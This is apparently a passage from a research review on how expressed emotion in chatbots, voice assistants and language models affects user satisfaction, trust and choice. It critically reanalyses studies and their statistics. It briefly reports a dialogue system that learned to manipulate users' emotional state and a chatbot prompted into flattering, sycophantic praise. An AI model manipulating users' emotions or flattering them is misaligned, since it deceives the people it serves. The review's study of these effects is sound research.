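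To teach their dialogue system to express emotion, Feng and colleagues had people label about 71,000 replies that human operators had written in an existing collection of booking conversations. Of these, 73% were neutral, 14% appreciative, 9% enthusiastic and 4% apologetic. Only 112 replies, or 0.2%, were compassionate. They used a language model to write more examples of the rarer kinds.

They built two pairs of systems. One pair used Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and the other used a chain of smaller programs for tasks such as understanding requests and choosing what to do next. In each pair, one system recognised the user's emotion and expressed emotion itself, while the other did neither.

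The emotional version of the chain also learned from the user's mood. Feng and colleagues trained both chains in 15,000 conversations with a program that imitated users. Each chain lost a point per turn, gained 80 for completing the task and lost 40 for failing. The emotional chain lost a further two points in each turn where the user was neutral and four where the user was dissatisfied or abusive, but no extra points where the user was satisfied. It could not gain points for satisfaction, because that would have encouraged it to prolong pleasant conversations.

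After this training, the system expressed enthusiasm and appreciation more often, and compassion and apology less often. The trial therefore tested a mostly cheerful assistant, unlike the sympathetic programs of Klein and the Tokyo team. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their system "learns how to manipulate human emotional state" and say this would need more thought before real-world use.

In the trial, 40 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, received goals such as finding a restaurant in a certain area and price range. They talked to both systems in a pair, then answered whether each had provided everything they needed, and how they felt afterwards, from "very negative" to "very positive". Feng and colleagues collected 203 valid ratings for the Llama pair and 253 for the other:

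| System | Users who said the task succeeded | Feeling afterwards (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, no emotion | 81.9% | 3.97 |
| Llama, with emotion | 89.4% | 4.16 |
| Chain, no emotion | 79.8% | 3.85 |
| Chain, with emotion | 91.7% | 4.15 |

All four differences were significant at the 0.05 level. These ratings are much better evidence than judges' scores because they came from the people who had used the system. The question about feelings comes close to measuring satisfaction, though someone can feel fine after poor service or annoyed after good service.

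The emotional systems also completed more tasks, and people generally feel better when they get what they asked for. *EmoUS* (2023) describes the same group's earlier program for imitating users. Its simulated users were more positive in successful conversations, and were dissatisfied about 65% of the time when the system neglected them or repeated itself.

Task success could in principle explain the whole improvement in feelings. In both pairs, people would have to feel about 2.5 points worse after a failure than after a success, for example "negative" instead of slightly better than "positive". That difference is large but not absurd. If it were 1.5 points, success would explain 0.18 of the chain's 0.30-point gain, and the rest might come from the system's manner. Feng and colleagues do not report feelings separately for successful and failed conversations, so we cannot tell from the trial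 how much of the gain came from task success.

It is also unclear why emotion would help people book a taxi. Feng and colleagues call task success an objective measure, but in the trial users reported it themselves, and people may be more generous to a friendly assistant. In simulated conversations, where a program checked success, the emotional systems did not complete significantly more tasks. The emotional Llama also made up details slightly less often, in 1.4% of cases compared with 1.8%.

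Feng and colleagues tested expressed emotion separately only in simulations. The simulated user's average mood, on a scale from −1 to +1, was 0.337 with the plain chain and 0.361 with a version that only expressed emotion, a difference that was not significant. Mood rose significantly, to 0.405, only when the system also recognised emotion and learned from it. The simulated user had learned from the booking conversations, so these results are weak evidence about real people.

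The 40 people gave an average of 11 ratings each, and if the significance tests treated these as independent, the p-values overstate the evidence. Feng and colleagues removed inconsistent answers, such as those from people who rated one system higher on every question but preferred the other overall. Some of these people may have been careless, but others may have enjoyed the cheerful assistant and still wanted to use the plain one.

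In one of the published conversations, a user wrote that they were excited about their trip to Cambridge and asked about a gallery, and the emotional system began its answer with "I'm sorry". When the user asked why it was apologising, it apologised for the confusion. In another conversation, the emotional system apologised for not understanding a vague question about a hospital, asked what the user meant, and then found the right department. The plain system gave a similar user a hospital with "pizza hut" in its name, followed by a list of trains. The emotional system's reply was useful because it asked a question, which a system could do without apologising.

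## Customer-service bots and voice assistants rated by their users

Companies routinely ask customers to rate their service, so research on customer service measures satisfaction more directly than most work on embodied agents did. The systems are mostly text chatbots, which usually express emotion in a few cheerful or apologetic words. These words sometimes raise satisfaction, depending largely on what customers expect, how they already feel and whether the bot solves their problem.

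### A bot that is "delighted" to help

Managers generally advise service staff to sound pleased, because customers tend to rate cheerful employees higher. *Bots with Feelings* (Han, Yin and Zhang, 2023) tested whether the same is true of chatbots, in three experiments described in Georgia Tech's *Cheerful Chatbots Don't Necessarily Improve Customer Service* (2022). The cheerful chatbots used words such as "delighted", "happy" and "excited", and more exclamation marks than the neutral ones.

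In the first experiment, 155 participants sought help with an item missing from an order. Han and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to a human agent or a bot, and to cheerful or neutral messages. Participants rated the quality of the service and their overall satisfaction. Cheerfulness improved the human agents' ratings more than the bots', on which it had no detectable effect. With just under 40 people in each of the four groups, the experiment had less than a 60% chance of detecting a benefit of half a standard deviation, so it can rule out a large benefit from a cheerful bot but not a modest one.

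Han and colleagues explain the result by two opposing processes. One is emotional contagion, in which people pick up someone else's mood without noticing. The other is a reaction to having one's expectations contradicted. In an interview for Delve's *Why Friendly AI Chatbots Don’t Always Deliver Five-Star Customer Service*, published by McGill University's business school, Han said that the bots' cheerfulness did rub off on customers. But customers also expect machines to have no feelings. A bot that said it was happy contradicted that expectation, which lowered ratings and roughly cancelled out the effect of its cheerfulness.

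Customers may respond differently to a cheerful bot because they see the service relationship differently. In the second experiment, 88 people imagined returning a textbook through a customer-service bot. Those who saw their relationship with a service agent as social tended to appreciate the cheerful bot, while those who saw it as a transaction rated the service lower when the bot was cheerful. However, participants described their outlook only after the chat, so people the bot had irritated may have been more inclined to call the exchange a transaction.

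"I'm delighted to help" expresses self-oriented emotion, and that kind of emotion did not make people like the blackjack partner more either. Han and colleagues did not test a bot that said it was sorry about the missing item, so their result does not show that sympathy fails.

Xu, Zhang and Deng (2022), in *Enhancing customer satisfaction with chatbots*, found in two experiments that a social style of conversation led to higher satisfaction than a task-focused one, because the social bot seemed warmer. These results may differ from those of Han and colleagues because a social style covers more than cheerful adjectives.

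The amount of cheerfulness may also matter. In *AI-chatbots’ positive emotional expression may backfire* (2026), customers who already felt fairly or very positive were more satisfied the more cheerful the bot was. Among customers who felt little positive emotion, satisfaction rose with the bot's cheerfulness up to a point and then fell.

### Angry customers and a bot called Jamie

Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, in *Blame the Bot*, studied customers who were already angry. They varied how human the bot seemed, through a name, a face and the word "I", but not the emotion it expressed, so their results apply only indirectly to emotional bots. Still, expressing emotion also makes an agent seem more human, as it did with Max the card player, and Crolic and colleagues' explanation again involves expectations.

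They began with 461,689 chats between customers of a mobile phone company in one European country and its chatbot, which was shown as a cartoon young woman with a name and a page listing her likes and dislikes. Customers rated 34,639 of these chats (7.5%), giving an average of 2.16 stars out of five.

Every customer chatted with the same bot, so Crolic and colleagues counted how often each one typed its name as a sign of how much they treated it as human. They used software to measure the share of angry words in each chat. Their statistical model corrected for differences between customers who left a rating and those who did not. Neither anger nor using the name predicted satisfaction by itself, but the two together were associated with lower ratings (p = 0.05).

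This is weak evidence that a human-like bot annoys angry people. Customers rarely used the name, on average about three times per hundred chats. An angry customer might also type it to scold the bot, in which case bad service would have caused both the dissatisfaction and the use of the name.

One of the published figures also seems to be wrong. Crolic and colleagues report that using the name lowered satisfaction almost as much when anger was low (−0.329 on the model's scale) as when it was high (−0.350), and infer that any anger may be enough to produce the effect. They set "low" at one standard deviation below the average share of angry words, but that average was so close to zero that the result would be a negative share, which is impossible. Their model gives −0.329 only if the minus sign is dropped from that share.

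The experiments are better evidence because Crolic and colleagues randomly assigned people to a bot. Online participants read a story about a problem with a camera purchase and then used a simulated chat. The plain bot was called "the Automated Customer Service Center", and the human-like one was called "Jamie", had a face and used the word "I". Crolic and colleagues chose faces that other people had rated as neutral in expression and warmth, so a smile cannot explain the results.

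| Situation in the story | What participants rated | Plain bot | Jamie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken camera, "neutral" customer | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.44 |
| Broken camera, angry customer | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| Broken camera, sad customer | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 1.90 | 2.53 |
| Angry customer, unclear answer | The company (1 to 7) | 5.06 | 4.28 |
| Angry customer, unclear answer | Intention to buy (1 to 7) | 3.57 | 2.73 |

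Angry customers rated Jamie about half a star lower than the plain bot, and sad customers rated Jamie over half a star higher. Both differences were significant, but the difference for "neutral" customers was not. Crolic and colleagues attribute the contrast to anger making people look for someone to blame and punish, while sadness makes them passive.

The pattern is less secure than the table suggests. The key test in each of the five studies was whether Jamie's effect depended on the situation, and the p-values were 0.05, 0.02, 0.07, 0.04 and 0.04. If the effect were strong, at least some of these should have been much smaller.

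The experiments also didn't clearly separate angry customers from neutral ones. Beforehand, other people rated how angry each story would make them on a scale from 1 to 7. The angry version of the broken-camera story scored 6.06 and the neutral version 5.46. Crolic and colleagues wrote a new story for the later experiments, and its angry version also scored 5.46. By this measure, the same degree of anger came with no penalty for Jamie in one experiment and a clear penalty in the others. The scores are imprecise because only about 50 people rated each pair of stories, but they make it hard to say how angry a customer has to be before a human-like bot becomes a liability.

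### Expectations and a solved problem

Crolic and colleagues argue that a human-like bot raises expectations that it then fails to meet. In one experiment, participants rated before the chat how much they expected the bot to do for them, including whether it would say things to calm them down. Expectations averaged 5.50 out of 7 for Jamie and 4.94 for the plain bot. Both bots then did the same things in the chat. Afterward, participants' ratings of what they had received did not differ significantly (3.88 for Jamie and 4.09 for the plain bot), so Jamie's customers were more disappointed because they had expected more.

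The last experiment tested this explanation by changing the expectations directly, with 302 participants who had all read the angry story. Some first saw a message in which the bot said it would do its best, but was just a bot, "so please don't get your hopes too high". Without the warning, participants rated the company at 3.90 after talking to Jamie and 4.63 after talking to the plain bot. With it, the ratings were 4.32 and 4.25, and the difference was no longer significant.

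This supports the explanation, because the penalty for Jamie disappeared when expectations fell. Crolic and colleagues recommend that companies play down the abilities of human-like bots. But the warning came with a higher rating for Jamie and a lower one for the plain bot, so it did not improve ratings overall. The plain bot without the warning received the highest rating in the experiment.

Solving the customer's problem also closed the gap, without this drawback. In an experiment with 365 angry customers, half got a vague answer and a promise that someone would contact them, while the others learned that the camera had the feature they wanted and would arrive in time. Among customers who got the clear answer, Jamie and the plain bot did equally well. The clear answer also raised the company's average rating from 4.68 to 5.36. Averaged over the two outcomes, the type of bot made no significant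 difference.

The ratings in that experiment were of the company, not the chat, but the phone company's data show a similar pattern for satisfaction. The chatbot's software recorded a confidence score for its interpretation of each message. In the statistical model, a typical difference in this score was associated with a change in satisfaction about five times as large as the change associated with a typical difference in name use among angry customers. However, this comparison depends on the model's adjustments, since the simple correlation between confidence and ratings was zero.

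*The Effects of Chatbot Service Recovery With Emotion Words on Customer Satisfaction* (Yun and Park, 2022) used 380 survey responses to compare customers' views of chatbots that did and did not use emotion words to make up for a service failure. In both groups, customers who found the chatbot reliable were more satisfied, but those who found it empathetic were more satisfied only if it used emotion words. Emotion words therefore seem to have complemented reliable service rather than replaced it, although a survey cannot establish cause and effect here.

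A sympathetic manner can also make a bot seem more competent without improving its performance. *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (Brun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two customer-service chatbots that used language models, one of which was sensitive to the customer's emotions. The 30 participants saw the sensitive chatbot as more trustworthy and competent, but it did not resolve more of their issues. Brun and colleagues discuss these results as improved satisfaction, but the ratings they highlight are of the chatbot's character and ability.

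In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people discuss charitable giving with language models that had different personalities. People rated the pessimistic models as less trustworthy and less competent, and felt worse after talking to them, yet tended to donate more. A company that judged these agents by the donations they raised would prefer the ones that users trusted less.

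### Apologies with feeling

A bot has an obvious reason to express emotion when something has just gone wrong for a customer. Klein's program apologised in text and made people play longer, but it did not make them more satisfied. Recent studies have varied how much emotion an apology expresses.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, had 244 people label 20 pictures with the help of a chatbot. The chatbot suggested the right label for the first 12 and the wrong one for the last eight. Every version then apologised, explained its mistakes and promised to do better. The versions differed in how much emotion the chatbot expressed, whether it had a human identity, and whether it used non-verbal signals such as emoticons.

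People who met the more emotional chatbot felt more empathy for it, gave it more emotional support and were more willing to help it with its work, even after eight wrong answers in a row. But Li and colleagues studied kindness towards chatbots, not satisfaction with them, and customers who sympathise with a bot may still be dissatisfied with its service.

A robot's body language had a more limited effect. *Human–Robot Interaction Strategy of Service Robot with Insufficient Capability in Self-Service Shop* compares three apologies from a robot that could not do what a customer needed: speech alone, speech with sad movements and speech with surprised movements. Compared with speech alone, the sad movements made the robot easier to understand, made it seem more intelligent and gave people a better impression of it, but did not make people significantly more willing to use it again. The surprised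 movements did not improve any of these ratings, perhaps because surprise does not convey regret.

Expressive faces have a similar limit. *Facial expressions in conversational AI* (2025) describes them in its title as a trend that "boosts empathy but flops on trust".

Together with the work on cheerfulness and anger, these experiments suggest a rough rule. Expressed emotion is most likely to help when it acknowledges a failure or a mild complaint and the customer is not furious. It is riskiest when an angry customer's problem remains unsolved, because a bot that seems to care also seems able to help. The claim about angry customers is partly an extrapolation, since Crolic and colleagues made their bot more human without making it more emotional. None of these studies compared a sympathetic bot with a neutral one for angry customers, with and without a solution.

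### Emotion in a voice assistant

A voice assistant can also express emotion through prosody (the pitch, pace and rhythm of speech). Choi and Agichtein (2020), in *Quantifying the Effects of Prosody Modulation on User Engagement and Satisfaction*, tested this with ordinary owners of Amazon's Alexa devices. Their program, an entry in an Amazon competition, chatted about films, music, news, games and travel. Users could rate the conversation from one to five when it ended.

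Choi and Agichtein replaced common interjections in the program's replies with recordings such as "Aw man", and sometimes changed the pitch and speed to suggest excitement or hesitation. The words were otherwise the same. They compared conversations with the version before the change and the version after it:

| | Standard voice | Expressive voice |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,659 | 1,202 |
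| Conversations that users rated | 984 | 670 |
| Average user rating (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.47 |
| Average number of turns | 17.5 | 17.3 |

The users' own ratings differed by only 0.04 points between the groups. Chance would often produce a gap of that size in groups this large, even if the scores had a standard deviation of only one point, which would be low for a five-point scale. Choi and Agichtein mark several other results as significant but not this one. But they say in the abstract that expressive prosody "significantly increases both immediate and overall user satisfaction".

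The claim is based on a neural network's estimates of how satisfied the user was after each turn. Estimated satisfaction typically rose from one turn to the next, by 0.52 points with the expressive voice and 0.46 with the standard one, a 13% larger rise. But the network's estimates differed by an average of 0.77 points from the judgements of two members of Choi and Agichtein's own team. Estimates with errors that large could still reveal a small average difference, provided that the errors were similar for both voices.

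The increase in conversation length cited as support in the abstract is also small. Users spent 3.4 turns on a topic with the expressive voice and 3.3 with the standard one, but whole conversations were slightly shorter with the expressive voice. Choi and Agichtein tested 4,003 stretches of conversation from the standard version and 2,121 from the expressive one. Many of these came from the same user, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from that many independent samples.

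The estimated rise in satisfaction per turn varied by topic. It was about 30% larger for films and games but slightly smaller for music, where the program used the expressive recordings rarely and inconsistently. The gain was largest for travel, at 67%, but that estimate came from only 19 stretches of conversation.

Another weakness is that the two versions ran over different periods. The standard version ran from Monday 23 to Friday 27 July 2018, while the expressive version ran from 25 to 31 July, which included a weekend. Weekend users may rate a speaker differently from weekday users.

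Earlier evidence was mixed, according to Choi and Agichtein. Cohn and colleagues found that users rated Alexa highest in open-ended conversation when it used expressive interjections and filler words. Other researchers tested single answers with paid online workers and found that changes in prosody made the answers more informative but less natural.

### What the pooled estimates add

Meta-analyses include far more people than any of these experiments, but most compare bots with human staff, or human-like bots with plain ones, so emotion is only one of many features in the comparison.

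Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, pooled 943 results from 327 studies of robots, chatbots and algorithms in marketing, with 281,954 respondents. Customers tended to judge automated agents less favourably than human ones, but chose and bought from them as they would from people. Gelbrich and colleagues conclude that automated agents can be good substitutes without seeming human. The sense of dealing with a human-like being clearly helped only one of the three types and could do harm, whereas machine qualities such as speed and reliability helped all three.

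*A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes* (Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues, 2026) combined 468 results from 82,751 participants and also found that customers respond less favourably to AI agents on average. That average covers both replacing staff with AI and adding AI where there had been none.

*A meta-analysis of the effect of chatbot anthropomorphism on the customer journey* (Yanxia, Shijia and Yuyang, 2024) reports that human-like chatbots have a positive effect overall, though human-like features did not reduce customers' negative attitudes. The size of the benefit depended on the result of the service, which fits Crolic and colleagues' finding that how customers respond to a human-like bot depends on whether it solves their problem.

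The pooled estimate closest to expressed emotion comes from health care. Qin, Nan and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health*, combined 25 experiments with 4,525 participants, all of which compared agents with better and worse communication skills. The skills included empathetic responses and emotional expressiveness:

| Outcome | Average effect (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
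|---|---|---|
| Users' evaluations of the agent | 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.66 |
| Psychological outcomes | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |
| Use of the agent, or intention to use it | 0.11 | −0.05 to 0.26 |
| Health outcomes | 0.18 | −0.13 to 0.50 |

The confidence intervals for use and health, meaning the ranges of effects that fit the data reasonably well, include no effect. The benefit for evaluations means that about 67% of people who met the more skilled agent would rate it above the average for the less skilled one. Bickmore and Picard also found that people liked their agent Laura better when she was caring but did not visit more often. Qin and colleagues counted eleven skills, including emotion, humour, small talk, personalisation and explanation, and their averages do not separate the contribution of emotion from that of the others.

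## Short conversations with language models set to be warm or empathetic

Researchers can change a language model's prompt, the written instructions it receives before a conversation, to try to separate emotion from the other skills that Qin and colleagues pooled. In the most detailed experiment of this kind, telling the model to be competent raised people's trust about four times as much as telling it to be warm, and telling it to share the user's feelings did not detectably raise trust. Other researchers have found that people rate a model's sympathetic replies above those of human strangers, but tend to pick a human when they can choose who replies.

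### Eighteen exchanges with a chatbot

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi and colleagues had 115 people talk to Google's Gemini 2.0. Participants came from the University of Southern California's subject pool and the Los Angeles area, and their average age was 21. All knew they were talking to an AI. The researchers randomly assigned each person to discuss biology, nineteenth-century American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationship advice.

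They also randomly assigned 58 people to a chatbot that varied in warmth and competence, and 57 to one that varied in cognitive and affective empathy. Each quality had a minimal, a medium and a maximal setting, so each group had nine combinations. Everyone had two exchanges with each combination and then answered ten short questions. They measured trust, for example, with a single question ("To what extent do you trust this AI?") on a scale from 1 to 7. No question asked about satisfaction, and the closest one asked how useful the replies were.

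Kadambi and colleagues measure the strength of each effect with χ² (chi-squared), which compares the differences between settings with their uncertainty. With three settings, a value above about 6 is significant at the 0.05 level. For trust, the values were 290 for competence, 28 for cognitive empathy, 20 for warmth and 1.1 for affective empathy (p = 0.58).

The table gives the rise in ratings from the minimal to the medium setting, followed by the rise from the minimal to the maximal one:

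| Quality raised by the prompt | Trust | Usefulness | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | +1.97, +2.31 | +2.56, +3.02 | Not significant |
| Warmth | +0.54, +0.60 | +0.67, +0.53 | +1.02, +1.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.53, +0.50 | +0.75, +0.87 | +0.33, +0.37 |
| Affective empathy | Not significant | Not significant | +0.46, +0.49 |

Affective empathy is the setting closest to expressed emotion, and there is fairly good evidence that it did little for trust. A χ² of 1.1 means that no two settings differed by more than about 0.12 points. Given the uncertainty, affective empathy could still have raised trust by up to about a third of a point, but not by as much as competence did.

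Affective empathy made the chatbot seem more human, and people felt slightly closer to it (+0.27 from minimal to maximal empathy). Warmth had the largest effect on human-likeness, while neither competence by itself (p = 0.23) nor its combination with warmth (p = 0.15) had a significant effect. These results don't support the "capable" part of Kadambi and colleagues' statement in their discussion that the most human-like chatbots were "both capable and kind".

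### What the instructions changed

A prompt that asks for one quality can change others too. Kadambi and colleagues asked people how warm, competent and empathetic each version seemed, so it is possible to check. These are the changes from the minimal to the maximal setting:

| Quality raised by the prompt | Perceived warmth | Perceived competence | Perceived cognitive empathy | Perceived affective empathy |
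|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +2.83 | +0.40 | +1.33 | +1.68 |
| Competence | +0.86 | +2.97 | +1.02 | +0.45 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.32 | +0.80 | +0.31 | Not significant |
| Affective empathy | +1.31 | −0.25 (not significant) | +0.46 | +0.90 |

The comparison between warmth and competence in the first two rows is quite convincing. Each prompt changed its intended quality by nearly three points, but the competence prompt changed trust by 2.31 points and the warmth prompt by only 0.60.

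The effect of the cognitive-empathy prompt is harder to interpret. It barely changed how well people thought the chatbot understood them, and it raised perceived competence more than twice as much as it raised perceived understanding. In the warmth and competence group, the competence prompt added about 0.8 points of trust for every point of perceived competence. At that rate, the 0.80-point rise in perceived competence from the cognitive-empathy prompt would add about 0.6 points of trust, and the actual gain was 0.50. The same calculation predicts a gain of 0.8 in usefulness, and the actual gain was 0.87. This is only a rough check because the two groups contained different people, but the rise in perceived competence alone could account for the cognitive-empathy prompt's apparent effects on trust and usefulness.

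That may be because the two are hard to separate in a conversation about facts. A reply that addresses what someone is really asking is usually also a better answer. A similar cause may explain Bickmore and Schulman's finding that people slightly preferred an accurate Louise to an attentive but vague one.

Of the 57 people in the empathy group, 28 discussed biology or history, where there are few feelings to share, and only nine discussed relationships. The affective-empathy prompt also limited replies to eight sentences, so each sentence expressing empathy left one fewer for information. Affective empathy may build more trust when someone is upset, but nine people are too few to tell.

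The format probably exaggerated some differences. Participants talked to nine versions of the chatbot in one session and rated its warmth and competence after each, so most of them must have worked out what the researchers were varying. A chatbot that suddenly becomes curt or useless also stands out more than it would to someone who had used only that version. Few companies would release a minimally competent chatbot anyway. Raising competence from medium to maximal added 0.34 points of trust (p = 0.049), and raising warmth from medium to maximal added 0.06.

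Nobody checked whether the answers were correct, either, so a chatbot that sounded more confident without knowing more might have done just as well.

### Why more warmth did not mean more trust

Nearly all the gains in the experiment came from moving from the minimal to the medium setting. People rated the maximally warm chatbot 1.08 points warmer than the medium one, but they did not trust it more, find it more useful or find it significantly more human. They did not notice a difference between medium and maximal cognitive empathy, so the lack of further gains there may be due to the prompt.

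Rahman and Desai (2026), in *Vibe Check*, found signs that ratings can also fall again. They had 150 American adults plan a day trip to New York with a chatbot that used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and spent up to ten minutes on it. Each person met one of three versions, 50 people per version. The prompt set all five traits in the standard "Big Five" model of personality (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability) to low, medium or high. Average ratings were:

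| Rating | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.30 | 5.79 | 5.52 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 7) | 4.93 | 5.67 | 5.43 |
| Intention to use it (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 5.26 | 4.58 |
| Intelligence (1 to 5) | 3.88 | 4.31 | 3.82 |
| Human-likeness (1 to 5) | 2.82 | 3.48 | 3.06 |

The medium version scored highest on every measure, a pattern Rahman and Desai describe as an inverted U. It was significantly better than the low version on all six measures, but significantly better than the high version only on intelligence and likeability, although the abstract says it significantly outperformed both extremes. The gap in trust between the medium and high versions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38 after correction for multiple comparisons). With that correction, an experiment of this size has only about an even chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, so trust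 may either fall at high intensity or level off, as it did with Gemini.

The comments suggest that intensity can put people off. One person called the high version "exhausting" and found it less credible because it was like a teenage cheerleader. People described the low version as flat.

It is less clear what people were reacting to. Personality is much broader than emotion, and the prompt told all three versions to end every reply with a short emotional reaction, so they all expressed some emotion. The low version was not neutral either, because its prompt made it less conscientious and less agreeable, which are poor qualities in a trip planner. The high version was instructed to praise users with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!" Rahman and Desai acknowledge that praise and sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with the user, may have varied along with personality.

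People may also have liked the medium version because it resembled them. Most participants' own traits were closer to medium than to either extreme, and those whose personality was closer to the chatbot's rated it higher. But similarity depended so heavily on which version people used that the two explanations are hard to separate. After Rahman and Desai controlled for version, similarity explained only another 2.5% of the variation in trust (p = 0.049).

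Task success does not seem to explain the result, since 41 people finished planning with the medium version, compared with 44 with the low version and 45 with the high. The finding resembles that of the customer-service experiment, in which some customers' satisfaction rose and then fell as a bot became more cheerful. A month-long trial has since traced how reactions to language models change with the dose.

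### Choosing a human and rating the machine higher

In both experiments, the researchers decided which chatbot people talked to. Outside a laboratory, people first decide whether they want sympathy from a chatbot at all. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants make that decision in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*.

In the first of four studies, 152 people imagined themselves in 20 painful situations, such as visiting their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. After each one, they picked from a deck marked "HUMAN" or a deck marked "AI" and received a reply that really came from that source. Five undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies, and ChatGPT wrote the others. Participants then rated each reply on a seven-point scale, including how empathetic it was and whether it made them feel cared for.

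The second study repeated this with students. The third used human replies that earlier researchers had selected for quality, including some written by trained crisis responders. In the fourth, participants described six situations from their own lives and chose who should respond to each. The researchers then obtained replies to up to two of these situations, and participants rated the replies when they returned.

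| Study | Participants | Share of choices for a human | Lead of AI replies in ratings (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined situations | 152 online | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| Imagined situations | 196 students | 57.8% | 0.83 for empathy, 0.84 for feeling heard |
| Imagined situations, selected human replies | 195 students | 62.1% | 0.18 for empathy, 0.21 for feeling heard |
| Own experiences | 148 online | 58.4% | 0.26 for both |

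In all four studies, people chose the human more often than the AI but rated the AI's replies higher. Wenger and colleagues call this the "AI empathy choice paradox".

The preference for humans is reliable but modest, with people choosing the human about 57% of the time. Not everyone shared it. In the first study, 25% of people chose the AI most of the time, as did 26% in the fourth. In the second study, though, the 16% who mostly chose the AI may not have had different tastes from the rest. If every participant had a 57.8% chance of choosing the human each time, about 18% would choose the AI more often by luck alone. Wenger and colleagues likewise found almost no consistent differences between people in that study.

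The AI's lead in the ratings depended heavily on which humans it was compared with. The five human assistants had each written 40 replies to fictional people, which is unlikely to have brought out their best writing. When Wenger and colleagues used selected human replies instead, the lead shrank to about a quarter of its previous size. The human author was a stranger in every study. A friend's message might mean more even if it were clumsier, and the researchers say the results may not apply to people who know each other.

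People also rated only the replies they had chosen, so the comparison was not randomised. In the study of people's own experiences, the comparison includes the 119 people who had received a reply from each source, which leaves out anyone who always chose a human. The ratings of AI replies therefore exclude the people with the strongest objections to AI sympathy.

Participants thought the AI's replies took more effort than the human ones, and the more effort they saw in a reply, the more empathetic they found it. Wenger and colleagues had thought effort might give humans an advantage, because taking trouble over a message shows that the recipient matters. They are unsure whether participants believed the AI had made an effort or were answering as if it were a person.

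People could choose one source and rate the other higher without strictly contradicting themselves, because they chose before seeing the reply and rated it afterwards. Someone may want to hear from a person and still recognise that the machine wrote the better message. But in the first three studies people had 16 or 20 chances to learn which deck they rated higher, and they still chose the human more often overall. Ratings of a reply therefore seem a poor guide to where people will go for sympathy, just as ratings of the caring Laura did not predict how often people logged in.

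The online participants in the first study, who were 37 years old on average, made much the same choices as the students in the second, who were 19 on average. This is some reassurance about using student samples.

### What the AI label does

Wenger and colleagues always told people truthfully who had written a reply. Other researchers have deliberately mislabelled replies to separate the effect of the words from the effect of knowing the source.

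Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 people, who received replies about their own emotional situations. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some people that a human had. Those people found the replies more empathic and supportive than the others did, and felt better after reading them. Some suspected, without prompting, that the supposed human had used AI, and they rated the replies lower. Being told that a human wrote the reply made a difference mainly when the reply emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them.

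People can rate an AI's replies as more compassionate than human ones even when they know an AI wrote them. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, varied both who wrote a message and who people were told had written it. AI messages made people feel more heard than human messages did, but a message made people feel less heard when they believed it came from an AI. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, had 556 people compare replies to other people's experiences. They rated the AI's replies as more compassionate even when they knew who had written each one, and even when the human authors were crisis responders. A 2026 review, *AI-Generated Empathy*, describes the advantage of the AI's wording and the disadvantage of the AI label as "dueling effects".

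Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, measured both effects on the same texts. They used 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a possible break-up, half written by people and half by GPT-4, and labelled them as human or AI regardless of the real author. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they would be satisfied with the advice if they received it.

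In the first experiment, with 641 people, satisfaction averaged 4.02 for the AI's advice and 3.58 for the human advice. The label made no significant difference at the strict 0.01 threshold that Festor and colleagues set (p = 0.038). But they excluded 288 of the original 931 participants from the analysis for not remembering the label, which suggests that many people hardly noticed it.

In the second experiment, with 500 people, a symbol and a reminder on every page made the label hard to miss. Advice labeled as human then scored 3.91 for satisfaction, and advice labeled as AI scored 3.60 (p = 0.002). The actual author still made nearly twice as much difference, with AI-written advice scoring 4.05 and human-written advice 3.46. However, the participants only imagined having asked for help.

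Ratings of affective empathy, by contrast, did not differ significantly in either experiment according to who had really written the advice. In the second, people saw less affective empathy in advice they believed was by an AI (3.08, compared with 3.41). They rated the statement that the author "seems to experience similar emotions or situations as the advisee", which is hard to believe of a language model, however good its wording. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) note more generally that people see AI as unable to feel, care or be invested in a relationship.

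This may explain Kadambi and colleagues' results. Their participants all knew they were talking to an AI, so it may be that a claim to share their feelings had little effect, while a clear answer would have been equally useful from any source. The experiment can't test this explanation because it had no group who thought they were talking to a person. Almost any chatbot that a company offers openly is also labelled as an AI, so experiments in which people don't know who or what wrote the replies probably overstate what expressed emotion achieves in practice.

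The label can also affect trust. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, varied the stated author of medical advice. People rated advice labelled as written by a human as more reliable than advice labelled as written by an AI (by 0.28 standard deviations) and as more empathic (by 0.27). Advice labelled as the joint work of a human and an AI did no better than advice labelled as AI alone. The label did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand.

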